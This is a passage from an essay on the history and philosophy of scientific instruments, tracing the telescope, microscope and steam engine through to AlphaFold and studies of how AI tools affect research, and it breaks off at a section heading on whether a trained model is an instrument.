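In Ptolemy's system, the Earth stands still at the centre. Venus moves on a small circle whose centre goes round the Earth, always in line with the Sun, and this circle lies nearer to us than the Sun does. The angle α between the Sun and the Earth, as seen from Venus, is therefore always larger than 90°, so the lit fraction k of the disc we see stays below one half. Venus could be a crescent but never a full disc. If the small circle were beyond the Sun instead, Venus would never be a crescent. Galileo had seen both shapes, and Venus looked smaller when it was rounder, so it was further away then. Venus therefore had to pass both behind and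 in front of the Sun, which means that it circles the Sun.

Galileo wrote that "we are absolutely compelled" to say that Venus circles the Sun, and he was right. But in the same sentence he said this of all the other planets, and he presented the result as support for Nicolaus Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet. The phases of Venus don't show that Copernicus was right, because they also fit a system that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had already proposed, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

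Observations of the phases of Venus could not distinguish Brahe's system from Copernicus's. The phase depends only on where the Sun and the Earth are relative to Venus. Brahe's system is Copernicus's with the Earth's motion subtracted from the positions of all three bodies. This leaves their relative positions unchanged, so both systems predict the same phases on the same dates.

The Jesuits saw the gap in the argument, or at least took advantage of it. In May 1611 the Jesuit Odo van Maelcote confirmed Galileo's discoveries in a lecture at a banquet for him. According to Ledvoňová, he admitted that the Jesuits had at first taken the changes in Venus for a defect of their telescope. He would not say whether Venus would look full again or whether its path around the Sun caused the phases. The order adopted Brahe's system in 1620. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only with far more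 precise telescopes. In 1729 James Bradley reported that stars appear to shift slightly during the year because the Earth is moving while their light arrives, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the change in a nearby star's apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun.

### Where Kepler's laws came from

Kepler made the biggest step in planetary theory at this time without a telescope. In 1609, while Galileo was still learning to grind lenses, Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion. A planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He worked from measurements that Brahe had made with large sighting instruments and the naked eye before his death in 1601.

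Mars was especially hard to predict. According to the translator of Galilei, in 1593 the planet stood nearly 5° from its calculated place, about ten times the width of the Moon. Kepler found a circular orbit that reduced the error to 8 minutes of arc, roughly a quarter of the Moon's width. Most astronomers would have been delighted with that, but Kepler knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate, so he rejected the circle and eventually tried an ellipse. The precision of Brahe's data mattered more here than anything a telescope could have shown, since in 1610 a telescope could show that Venus had phases but could not measure a planet's position better than Brahe had.

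The telescope also helped the new astronomy by removing objections. Critics asked how the Moon could keep up with a moving Earth. Kepler replied in 1611 that Jupiter plainly moves and keeps four moons. In 1687, seventy-seven years after Galileo's first notes on Jupiter, Isaac Newton used telescopic measurements of those moons to argue that the force holding them to Jupiter weakens with the square of the distance, as the Sun's pull on the planets does.

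The theory of the telescope also came after the instrument. Galileo claimed to have built his telescope through a deep study of refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass, but this was at least an exaggeration. In October 1610, months after publishing his discoveries, he was still asking a friend for a copy of Kepler's earlier book on optics. Kepler's *Dioptrice* of 1611 explained how the two lenses work together and proposed a different telescope with two convex lenses, which Kepler never built but astronomers later adopted. Kepler had only an approximate rule for how glass bends light. René Descartes published the exact rule in 1637.

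### Did Galileo have good grounds to trust the telescope?

In *Against Method* (1975), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that science sometimes advances only because people ignore good scientific practice. His example was Galileo, who he thought had no sound reason in 1610 to believe what a telescope showed in the sky.

Nobody doubted that the telescope worked on Earth. In 1611, guests on a hill in Rome used one to read the letters on a building at least two miles away. They could discount the coloured fringes and blurs because they already knew what letters and buildings looked like close up, but nobody had seen Jupiter close up. The followers of Aristotle also thought the heavens were made of a different material and obeyed different laws, so they had a principled reason not to assume that a telescope that worked on buildings would work on the stars.

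Observations of the sky also gave people reason to doubt the telescope. Observers at Bologna saw stars double. The telescope enlarged the Moon about as expected but fixed stars much less. Galileo reported mountains all over the Moon but a perfectly smooth outer edge. One of his published pictures shows a round crater in the middle of the Moon, so large that it should have been visible to the naked eye, but no such crater can be seen. Astronomers could have separated the real sights from the false ones only with Kepler's theory, and Feyerabend thought a magnifying glass refuted it. According to Kepler, we see an image at the point where the rays entering the eye would meet if traced backwards. For an object at the focus of a magnifying glass, that point is infinitely far away, but the object doesn't look infinitely far away.

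According to Feyerabend, Galileo trusted the telescope because it agreed with Copernicus. If Copernicus was right, the disc of Venus should look nearly forty times larger in area when the planet is close to us than when it is far away. To the naked eye, the planet's brightness hardly changes, so Copernicus seemed to be wrong. The telescope showed Venus growing as Copernicus required. Galileo took this match as evidence both that Copernicus was right and that the telescope was reliable. In Feyerabend's view, he was using two refuted ideas to support each other.

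The phases of Venus weaken this example. When Venus is close, it is a thin crescent, so its larger disc sends us little extra light. Copernicus's system should therefore produce roughly the steady brightness that had counted against it. Galileo's pictures of the Moon are also less of a problem than they seem. Ledvoňová reports two explanations for the monstrous crater, that Galileo exaggerated it to show how light and shadow fell, or that a hurried engraver got it wrong. Galileo knew that the plates were poor and planned better ones. Kepler's rule fails to predict how far away an image seems to be, but the argument about Jupiter depends only on the positions of the dots relative to the planet.

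Biagioli's evidence is the strongest against Feyerabend. If trust in the telescope had depended on agreement with Copernicus, people who rejected Copernicus should have seen or accepted something else. But the Jesuits, who were not Copernicans, accepted Jupiter's moons after several weeks of nightly records, and Horky, who opposed Galileo, drew the same dots. The Roman mathematician Luca Valerio argued in 1611 that the same telescope, pointed the same way at the same planet, could not by itself show three stars on one side one night and a different number there the next. Galileo made the same point by promising 10,000 scudi to anybody who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around the others. *Relativism, a Case Study*, a study of Feyerabend's philosophy, reports that other critics have accused him of choosing Galileo's statements in a biased way.

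Feyerabend was right that in 1610 no theory justified trusting the telescope, and that the people at Bologna could not have settled the matter in two evenings. A rule telling astronomers to drop any theory that conflicted with plain observation would also have made them abandon Copernicus's system too early. But astronomers can have good grounds to trust an instrument before anyone can explain it, if its results show patterns that the instrument alone could not produce.

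Galileo also had better grounds for some claims than for others. In November 1610 he announced that Saturn was three bodies, almost touching, which never moved relative to one another, so he had no changing positions to follow. Two years later the side bodies had vanished, and he began to think that what he had seen through his telescope was an illusion. Christiaan Huygens, using a magnification of about a hundred, later worked out that Saturn has a ring, which we sometimes see edge-on. Kepler was so impressed by the new view of the Moon that he declared it certain that water flowed down from its southern mountains into vast northern lakes.

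### Hooke's boxes and Leeuwenhoek's animals

In 1665 Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, published *Micrographia*, a famous book of microscope observations with large engravings of a flea, a louse and the eye of a fly. Hooke also cut a thin slice of cork and saw rows of tiny empty boxes, which he called cells. He used this observation to explain why cork is light and springy, arguing that it consists mostly of air in closed chambers. But he was looking at the dead walls of plant cells, and had no reason to think that all living things are built from cells.

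Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, saw much smaller things with a simpler instrument. He looked through a single lens, a bead of glass a few millimetres across, mounted between two metal plates and held almost against his eye. In October 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society about creatures he had seen in water, so small that thousands of them could fit in the space of a grain of sand. Some were bacteria. The society asked its members to repeat the observation, and after earlier attempts failed, Hooke showed the creatures to a meeting in November 1677. Leeuwenhoek had also sent signed statements from witnesses in Delft, but like Galileo, he kept his best methods to himself.

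People therefore accepted the microbes nearly as quickly as they had accepted Jupiter's moons, but very little happened next. Nobody knew what the microbes did, where they came from or whether they mattered. By 1692 Hooke was complaining that Leeuwenhoek was almost the only person still doing serious work with a microscope. Biologists did not agree that all plants and animals are made of cells until about 1839, or that microbes cause particular diseases until the 1870s and 1880s.

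### Why it took so long

The traditional explanation for the long gap is bad lenses. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, which gives everything a coloured fringe, and it focuses light from its edge at a different point from light through its middle. Most people preferred compound microscopes, whose two or more lenses magnified these faults along with the specimen. By the 1750s telescope makers had learned to cancel the colours by pairing lenses made of two kinds of glass, but such pairs are hard to make at the size a microscope needs. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, published a way to space several corrected pairs so that their remaining errors cancelled out. Good microscopes were on sale within a few years, and the cell theory followed within the decade.

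This explanation fits the dates, but the single-lens microscope counts against it. Leeuwenhoek's best surviving lens magnifies more than 250 times and shows details little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The biologist Brian Ford took photographs through it in the 1980s and found them remarkably clear. In the early 1830s the botanist Robert Brown used a single lens to describe the nucleus, the dark spot inside plant cells. So people could have seen a great deal before 1830 if they had been willing to strain their eyes looking through a tiny lens.

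Another answer, which fits the germ theory better than the cell theory, is that specimens were hard to study. Most animal tissue is soft, wet and nearly transparent, so microscopists needed ways to harden it, cut it very thin and dye its parts in different colours. Most of these methods came into general use after 1850, too late to explain the timing of the cell theory. They help explain why the germ theory came later, since bacteria in diseased tissue are extremely hard to find without a dye.

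Marian Fournier's *The Fabric of Life* (1996) connects the enthusiasm for microscopes in the 1660s with the hope of finding the tiny machinery that philosophers such as Descartes had imagined inside living bodies. Interest faded once microscopes had contributed what they could to that debate. Marc Ratcliff, in *The Quest for the Invisible* (2009), thinks historians have exaggerated this lull. In the 1740s Abraham Trembley amazed Europe by cutting up a small freshwater animal and watching each piece grow into a whole one, and in the 1770s and 1780s Otto Friedrich Müller sorted hundreds of microscopic creatures into species.

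These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different delays. Poor compound microscopes probably held back the study of animal tissue, where fine texture matters most. The lack of a research question seems to have mattered more for microbes, since Leeuwenhoek had seen them clearly enough but no theory of the time gave them a role.

### Globules and mesosomes

Microscopists also made their best-known false discovery in animal tissue. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that muscle, nerve, skin and other tissues all consisted of round globules about 1/300 of a millimetre wide, and other observers agreed. The result was attractive because it gave all animal life one basic unit, as the cell theory later did.

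In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin looked at the same tissues through one of Lister's improved microscopes. They saw that muscle consists of fibres with fine stripes across them, and they found no globules in muscle or nerve. A poor lens spreads each bright point into a small disc with a halo, so almost any fine texture seen through it looks like a heap of little balls. The globules were the same size in every tissue, which should have been a warning that the blur came from the lens, not the tissue. Some observers were probably also seeing real things, such as fat droplets or cell nuclei, which made the mistake harder to sort out.

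More than a century later, the way specimens were prepared produced a spurious result. In the 1950s biologists began to examine bacteria with electron microscopes, which use a beam of electrons instead of light. They found folded pockets in the cell membrane and named them mesosomes. For about twenty years researchers looked for their function and suggested that they helped the cell breathe, divide or separate its copies of DNA. The pockets had formed during preparation, when the bacteria were chemically hardened, dried and embedded in plastic so that they would survive the vacuum and the beam.

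In the 1970s and early 1980s several groups froze bacteria very quickly, without the chemicals, and found few or no mesosomes. When researchers applied the chemicals first, the folds came back. Jacques Dubochet, whose fast-freezing method later earned him a share of a Nobel prize, was among those who found none in frozen cells. Most microbiologists now regard mesosomes as damage caused by the chemicals.

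Historians and philosophers disagree about how this conclusion was justified. Nicolas Rasmussen has argued that the microbiologists followed no general rule, such as trusting whatever several methods agree on. For years their methods gave conflicting results, and each method had defenders. Sylvia Culp replied that the evidence eventually converged, as preparations relying on different assumptions increasingly agreed. Her argument is close to Ian Hacking's argument for believing what microscopes show. On either view, it took a better lens to expose the globules as artifacts and a gentler preparation to expose the mesosomes.

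### Cells, germs and the limit of light

The botanist Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells. Theodor Schwann looked for similar nuclei in animal tissue, used them to recognise cells even where no walls were visible, and in 1839 extended the claim to animals. The new lenses made this much easier, but they did not correct Schleiden and Schwann's mistaken belief that new cells formed out of fluid, rather like crystals. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow persuaded most biologists that cells come only from the division of other cells, largely by following the same kinds of tissue through successive stages of growth.

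Much of the evidence for the germ theory came from experiments. Louis Pasteur showed that boiled broth stayed clear for months in flasks that let in air but trapped dust, and went bad once dust reached it. In 1876 Robert Koch, a German country doctor, published evidence that he could grow the anthrax bacterium outside the animal, watch it form hardy spores, and give mice the disease with the material he had grown. Leeuwenhoek had already seen bacteria, but Koch's experiments showed that they could cause disease in mice. The germ theory also provided the explanation that Semmelweis had lacked when he made hospital staff wash their hands.

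According to the Nobel Prize's *Revealing secrets on a tiny scale*, Koch reportedly wrote to the microscope manufacturer Carl Zeiss that "a large part of my success I owe to your excellent microscopes". By then the physicist Ernst Abbe had enabled the Zeiss company to design its lenses by calculation. In 1873, Abbe had also described a limit that no ordinary microscope could overcome, however well its lenses were ground.

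Imagine a specimen with fine parallel lines a distance d apart. The lines split the light that passes through them into a direct beam and weaker side beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle at which the side beams leave. To form an image of the lines, the lens has to collect the direct beam and at least one side beam. The best arrangement sends the direct beam in at one edge of the lens and a side beam in at the opposite edge. If the lens accepts light up to an angle θ from its axis, the wavelength is λ, and n is the refractive index of the material between specimen and lens, the finest spacing it can show is

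d = λ/(2n sin θ)

With green light and the best lenses, the smallest detail a microscope can resolve is about 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre, so most bacteria are visible and most viruses are not. Abbe demonstrated his theory by blocking some of the beams inside the microscope, which could make the lines in the image vanish or make twice as many appear as were in the specimen. Microscopists could use the theory to work out which fine details in an image not to trust, whereas Galileo had no such theory when he observed Saturn.

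They also learned from it what to change. Electrons can have a much shorter wavelength than visible light, and Ernst Ruska's electron microscope of 1933 used them to pass the limit. More recent microscopes get around the limit while still using light, by switching glowing molecules on and off and combining many images. That work won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### The same order at different speeds

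With both the telescope and the microscope, people saw new things before they had much reason to trust the observations, and they trusted them before anyone could explain them. Astronomers accepted Jupiter's moons about nine months after the first sighting, and Newton explained their orbits seventy-seven years after it. Leeuwenhoek described microbes in a 1676 letter and others accepted them about a year later, but Koch's work on anthrax came two centuries after the letter. Microscopists were still arguing in the 1820s about what animal tissue contained. Kepler supplied a theory of the telescope almost immediately, while Abbe's theory of the microscope came after the cell theory and shortly before Koch's paper on anthrax.

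Much of the difference probably comes from whether observers had something to check their observations against. Jupiter's moons move in regular cycles, so Galileo could work out their periods and publish their positions for the spring of 1613 in advance. A sceptic with a decent telescope could then compare the forecast with the sky. A slice of muscle has no regular motion to predict. Until Lister built a better lens, someone who doubted the globules could only look again through another bad one, and would probably have seen them too.

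## Whether new instruments bring about new science

The telescope and the microscope revealed new facts, sometimes long before anyone could explain them. Some historians think science usually advances this way, with new instruments coming before new theories. If they are right, a prediction tool could bring about much new science without explaining anything itself.

### Price, Dyson, Kuhn and Galison

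Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued in the 1980s that scholars had overemphasized great thinkers and neglected laboratory craft. He considered Galileo's telescope a typical case because Galileo had not built it to test Copernicus's theory. Price used the term "instrumentalities" for laboratory methods of doing something to nature or to data, a definition that would cover a computer program as well as a lens.

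The battery fits Price's account well, since it led to chemical discoveries that Alessandro Volta did not have in mind when he built it. He announced the first one in 1800, after a long argument with Luigi Galvani about why dead frogs' legs twitch. Within weeks of hearing about it, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle had used one to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and in 1807 Humphry Davy used larger ones to isolate sodium and potassium.

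In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years, which he linked to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud, Einstein and quantum mechanics, and about twenty tool-driven ones. Concept-driven revolutions explain old things in new ways, he wrote, while tool-driven ones discover new things that people then have to explain. This distinction is more useful than the count, because Dyson didn't list all twenty and someone else could easily classify some of the revolutions differently. For example, he credited the structure of DNA to X-ray diffraction, although James Watson and Francis Crick found it by building models that had to fit the chemistry as well as the X-ray pictures.

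Dyson was arguing with Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described long periods in which scientists share a framework, or paradigm, and solve puzzles within it. When enough results do not fit, a new framework replaces the old one. Kuhn gave instruments a role, but he thought that the framework largely determines what people build and what they think they are seeing. For example, in the 1740s experimenters who believed electricity was a fluid tried to collect it in a vessel of water, and so discovered the Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge. Astronomers recorded Uranus at least seventeen times before 1781 without realising it was a planet. The Uranus example also supports Price, since William Herschel noticed something odd about it largely because his home-made telescope showed a small disc where other people's showed a point.

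Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, gave priority to neither theory nor instruments. His *Image and Logic* (1997) follows the detectors of particle physics and treats theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as three groups with their own skills and histories. Some instrument makers wanted pictures, so they built cloud chambers and later bubble chambers, in which a particle leaves a visible track. A single good photograph could establish that a new particle existed. Others built electronic counters and argued from statistics. Both traditions lasted through large changes in theory. Galison compares the three histories to rows of bricks whose joints don't line up, so that when one row breaks, the others hold the wall together.

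Galison's account seems closest to what happened in the seventeenth century, when Kepler found his laws without a telescope and Galileo used a telescope without much theory of optics. But it gives no general rule about whether theory or instruments come first, so we have to look at individual cases.

### The steam engine

The steam engine is an often-cited example of a device that led to a science. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine turned less than 1% of the heat from its coal into work. In the 1760s James Watt, who had been repairing a model of the engine at Glasgow University, realised that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of water, so he condensed the steam in a separate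 vessel.

Watt had no theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked in 1824 whether there was any limit, whatever the design of the engine. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using up work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose somebody had a better engine, which got more work out of the same heat between the same two temperatures. It could drive Carnot's engine backwards, which would return all the heat to the boiler, and there would still be some work left over. Together the two engines would produce work from nothing, for ever. As that is impossible, no engine can beat the reversible one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures. In modern form it is

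η = 1 − T_c/T_h

Here η is the share of the heat that becomes work, and T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent.

Carnot believed that heat was a fluid which the engine passed on without using up, much as a mill wheel passes on water. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired Carnot's argument by basing it on a different principle, that heat does not flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, which holds for stars and living cells as well as for engines. The theory eventually helped engineers too, when Rudolf Diesel designed a new engine in the 1890s by starting from Carnot's limit.

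Newcomen depended on some earlier science, since seventeenth-century experimenters had already shown that air has weight and that people can make a vacuum. But the theory of heat engines came more than a century after his engine, and largely because the engine was there to study. Unlike the telescope, which scientists used to observe other things, the steam engine was itself what they were trying to explain.

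AI tools could lead to new science in this way too. A systematic theory of why networks with far too many weights predict so well would be a scientific advance in our understanding of networks and learning, but it might not help us understand protein folding.

### Relativity

The usual counterexample is Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which he developed in 1905 without using a new instrument or doing an experiment. He began with an oddity in existing theory. When a magnet and a coil of wire move relative to each other, a current flows in the coil. Physicists explained the current one way if the magnet was moving and another way if the coil was, although the current was the same. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that the speed of light doesn't depend on the speed of its source. From these assumptions he worked out that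 a moving clock must run slow.

People who think tools drive science can still reply that Einstein's starting point, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, summed up decades of work with batteries, coils and magnets. Galison adds in a later book that patents for synchronising distant clocks by electrical signals were part of Einstein's world at the Swiss patent office. Both points seem right, but they don't seem enough to explain Einstein's theory, since many other physicists knew Maxwell's work and many other clerks must have read about clocks.

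The general theory of relativity (1915) is a more mixed case. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by what astronomers now put at 43 seconds of arc per century. He could do this only because astronomers had timed Mercury through telescopes for generations. But a better telescope would not have explained the discrepancy. It went unexplained for more than fifty years, until Einstein accounted for it with a theory he had been developing for other reasons.

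### Krauss's count of Nobel prizes

A few cases can't establish a general pattern, but *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) covers all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel prize between 1901 and 2022, classifying them mostly from the prize-winning papers. Of these, 149 (28 per cent) were themselves methods or instruments, and the other 384 were experimental or theoretical findings. This is strong evidence against the claim that Nobel prizes don't go to techniques, and it makes the 2024 chemistry prize look less unusual.

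Krauss then picked out the ten tools that scientists had used most in making the 533 discoveries. They are X-ray diffraction, the centrifuge, modern statistics, the particle accelerator, electrophoresis and partition chromatography (which both separate mixtures of molecules), the electron microscope, nuclear magnetic resonance, the laser and PCR. Each led to at least four later prizes.

Most of the ten tools began when someone ran into the limits of an existing one. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because his microscope wasn't good enough for studying small particles, and his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge didn't separate proteins well enough. An exception is Charles Townes, who built the maser, the forerunner of the laser, without a particular use in mind. The inventors were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for other winners,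 and most of the tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. Krauss concludes that the best new tools come more often from practical defects in earlier tools than from theory.

AlphaFold began with a bottleneck too, though it came from a large team at one of the world's richest companies.

How much the count proves depends partly on how Krauss classified tools and discoveries. The choice of the ten tools involved some judgement. Ronald Fisher's statistics never won a Nobel prize, and Krauss included PCR, as a recent example, over the particle detector, which was on the threshold. Some of the coding is also crude. A discovery counts as opening a new field if a Google Scholar search for "field of" that subject returns at least 25 results. Krauss decided whether a discoverer worked at a leading university using a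 2021 ranking, even for work done in 1912. With only ten tools, the difference between the 30 per cent that came from top universities and the 38 per cent of other winning discoveries that did means very little.

The definition of a tool causes more trouble. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, studied the same prizes and 228 other major discoveries. A quarter of the discoveries made since 1900 did not combine observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, but according to Krauss all of them needed a sophisticated method or instrument. Krauss includes mathematics among these methods, so special relativity, which the paper names as a discovery made without an experiment, still counts as one that needed a tool. If mathematics is a tool, nothing in modern physics could be a counterexample, and the thesis amounts to the claim that scientists use what they have learned. It is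 worth arguing about only if it concerns instruments such as microscopes and centrifuges.

Krauss also studies only successful tools. Krauss admits that we see only the methods that made it into print, but still concludes that the likelihood of new discoveries "rises sharply" once somebody develops a major new tool. The data can't show this, because Krauss identifies the major tools by the discoveries that followed them. To find out how often new tools lead to discoveries, we would have to list them as they appeared, including the forgotten ones, and follow them forward. We would have to do this for a long time, because Leeuwenhoek's microscope would have looked like a disappointment for most of two centuries.

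Finally, a discovery can need a tool without being caused by it. Krauss writes that the ten tools "sparked" and "triggered" later discoveries, but most of the evidence shows only that the discoverers used them. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray pictures were indispensable to finding the structure of DNA in 1953, but Max von Laue had discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, so the tool can't explain why the discovery came when it did. Biologists also had to become convinced that DNA carries heredity, and chemists had to learn to prepare it well. Krauss's showpiece is LIGO, the pair of detectors that found gravitational waves in 2015 by measuring a change in distance of one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Nobody would have built it if Einstein had not predicted the waves a century earlier, and physicists also spent decades calculating what the signal should look like. It seems fairer to say that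 a new tool removes one obstacle, and that discoveries follow quickly if few others remain.

### What happened after AlphaFold

AlphaFold gives researchers a better chance of telling whether a new instrument caused the science that followed it or merely coincided with it, because its effect on biology was sudden and largely unexpected. In July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, and hardly anyone had expected the predictions to be so good.

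Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold 2 (the 2021 version) for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, with support from Google DeepMind. They analysed about 5 million academic publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They followed the papers that cite AlphaFold 2, and the papers that cite those. They compared the researchers who wrote these papers with researchers who built on other recent advances, and with those doing ordinary structural biology.

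Researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent above the baseline. Their proteins tended to be less like those already in the archive, though the structures were less sharp. They published only slightly more papers, 2.5 per cent more for individual researchers and 5.1 per cent more for laboratories, about the same gain as from other recent advances. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in a clinical article.

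Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say clearly that these are associations. Laboratories with more money or ambition may have taken up AlphaFold first, and citing a paper is not the same as using the tool. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a study of the whole field, suggests that this matters a lot. It found that the rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment has hardly changed since AlphaFold arrived. Both results can be true if the busiest laboratories were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite another economist's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to do so. In that case, much of the 45 per cent reflects which laboratories use AlphaFold rather than its effect on their work.

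Hill and Stein also measured the effect on other biologists. Of some 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so biologists learned little from the predictions for those proteins and much more from the predictions for the rest. Research on the previously unsolved proteins then rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by more towards the end of the period. Experimenters used the predictions as starting points for fitting their own data. But over about three years Hill and Stein saw no similar rise in early-stage drug research on the previously unsolved proteins.

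Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a related change among experimenters. They examined 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank and counted a protein as novel if nobody had already deposited a close relative. Before AlphaFold, the share of work on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above where the old trend would have put it. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins for which it gives high-confidence predictions, which makes a coincidence less likely, though halting a decline is far short of a revolution.

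These studies support a mild version of Price's thesis. A new device led biologists to study proteins they had neglected, and they learned things about them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson write that "this type of AI does not generate new scientific knowledge", and call it an engineering solution that can change the direction of research. That is fair if they mean explanations, but too harsh if they also mean the predicted shapes.

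### Whether AI narrows research

A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, 2026), points the other way. Hao, Xu and colleagues covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts. They found 310,957 such papers, 0.75 per cent of the total.

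Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To see what this did to science as a whole, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point p_i in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of n papers, found the centre c of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

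KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

Hao and colleagues call this the knowledge extent. It was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for the others, and the gap appeared in all six fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so people who use it crowd into the same areas.

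Hao and colleagues' title claims more than their comparison of AI papers with other papers shows. A small cluster of AI papers does not by itself shrink the range of subjects that the other 99 per cent cover. It would if scientists dropped other subjects to write AI papers, which is plausible given the rewards but hard to detect with this measure. Papers that share any technique are also probably closer together in subject than papers in general, so a comparison with papers that use PCR, for example, would help to show how much of the gap is due to AI. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

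Sun and colleagues suggest why AlphaFold might have widened research even if AI often narrows it. They imagine a researcher choosing between projects, and write z for how far a project lies from what people already know. If h(z) is the researcher's chance of success, the effect of a new tool is

r(z) = h_post(z)/h_pre(z)

where the two terms are the chances with and without the tool. When r falls as z rises, the tool helps most with familiar subjects, and researchers move towards them. An older technique called molecular replacement works like this, because it solves a new structure by starting from a known one that resembles it. When r rises with z, the tool helps most where people know least, and researchers move outwards. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold belongs to this second kind, because it seems to have learned physical and geometric regularities that hold beyond close relatives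 of known proteins. This is a simple model and they built it after seeing the result. But it gives a better question to ask of each new tool than whether "AI" is good for science.

### More ideas than experiments

Most scientists' daily use of AI has little to do with tools like AlphaFold. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. Google and MIT's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of scientists. It found that scientists use chatbots for general analysis, coding and drafting, and specialised models for making predictions and generating data.

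Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

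A backlog could be a good or bad sign. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which fits Hao and colleagues' worry about crowding. The answers are scientists' impressions of their own work, and the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Even so, a company that makes AI tools seems to have little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

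### Designing the next instrument

If experiments are now the bottleneck, AI might help more by improving the equipment than by proposing more experiments. A comment in Nature on 17 August 2026 argued that AI is most useful for designing new instruments. Hao and colleagues similarly end by calling for AI that expands "sensory and experimental capacity" and so helps scientists collect new kinds of data.

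Physicists have already begun to use algorithms to design instruments. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published fifty designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which an algorithm had found by adjusting the parts of a simulated instrument to make it more sensitive. In simulation, the designs outperformed physicists' plans for the next generation of detectors. The physicists then had to study the designs to work out why. Adrien (2026), in *L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues* ("AI now designs unexpected physics experiments"), describes a review of such work that Nature published on 2 September 2026.

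This method depends on a good simulation, which physicists have because they understand how light behaves in an interferometer. The algorithm could try millions of arrangements without anyone building them. Biologists have no comparable simulation of a living cell, so somebody would have to build and test each proposed instrument, and it would have to wait for testing just as the hypotheses do.

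## Whether a trained model is an instrument

Defining an instrument as anything that gives scientists access to facts they could not otherwise reach is too broad. That definition includes AlphaFold wherever its predictions are right, but it also includes encyclopedias, which are not instruments in the sense that a microscope is. The philosophers Paul Humphreys and Ian Hacking offer stricter accounts. Humphreys classified the ways an instrument can extend human powers, and Hacking asked what justifies believing what a microscope shows.

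### Extrapolation, conversion and augmentation

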